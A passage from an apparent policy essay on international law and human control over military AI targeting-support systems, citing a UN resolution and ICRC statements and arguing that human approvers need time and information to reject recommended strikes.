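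Work on decision-support systems is at an earlier stage. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 159 to two, with five abstentions, for a resolution affirming that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. That life cycle includes the stage when developers choose labels and thresholds, but the resolution is not binding and doesn't explain how the law applies to those choices. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system and recommends policy responses. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) also covers both.

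Three days after the Geneva conference ended, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). That wording is broad enough to cover software that only recommends targets. The expert group could make it concrete by requiring that anyone who approves a strike have the time and information to reject it. The checks on Lavender's targets, as the officers described them, would have failed that test.
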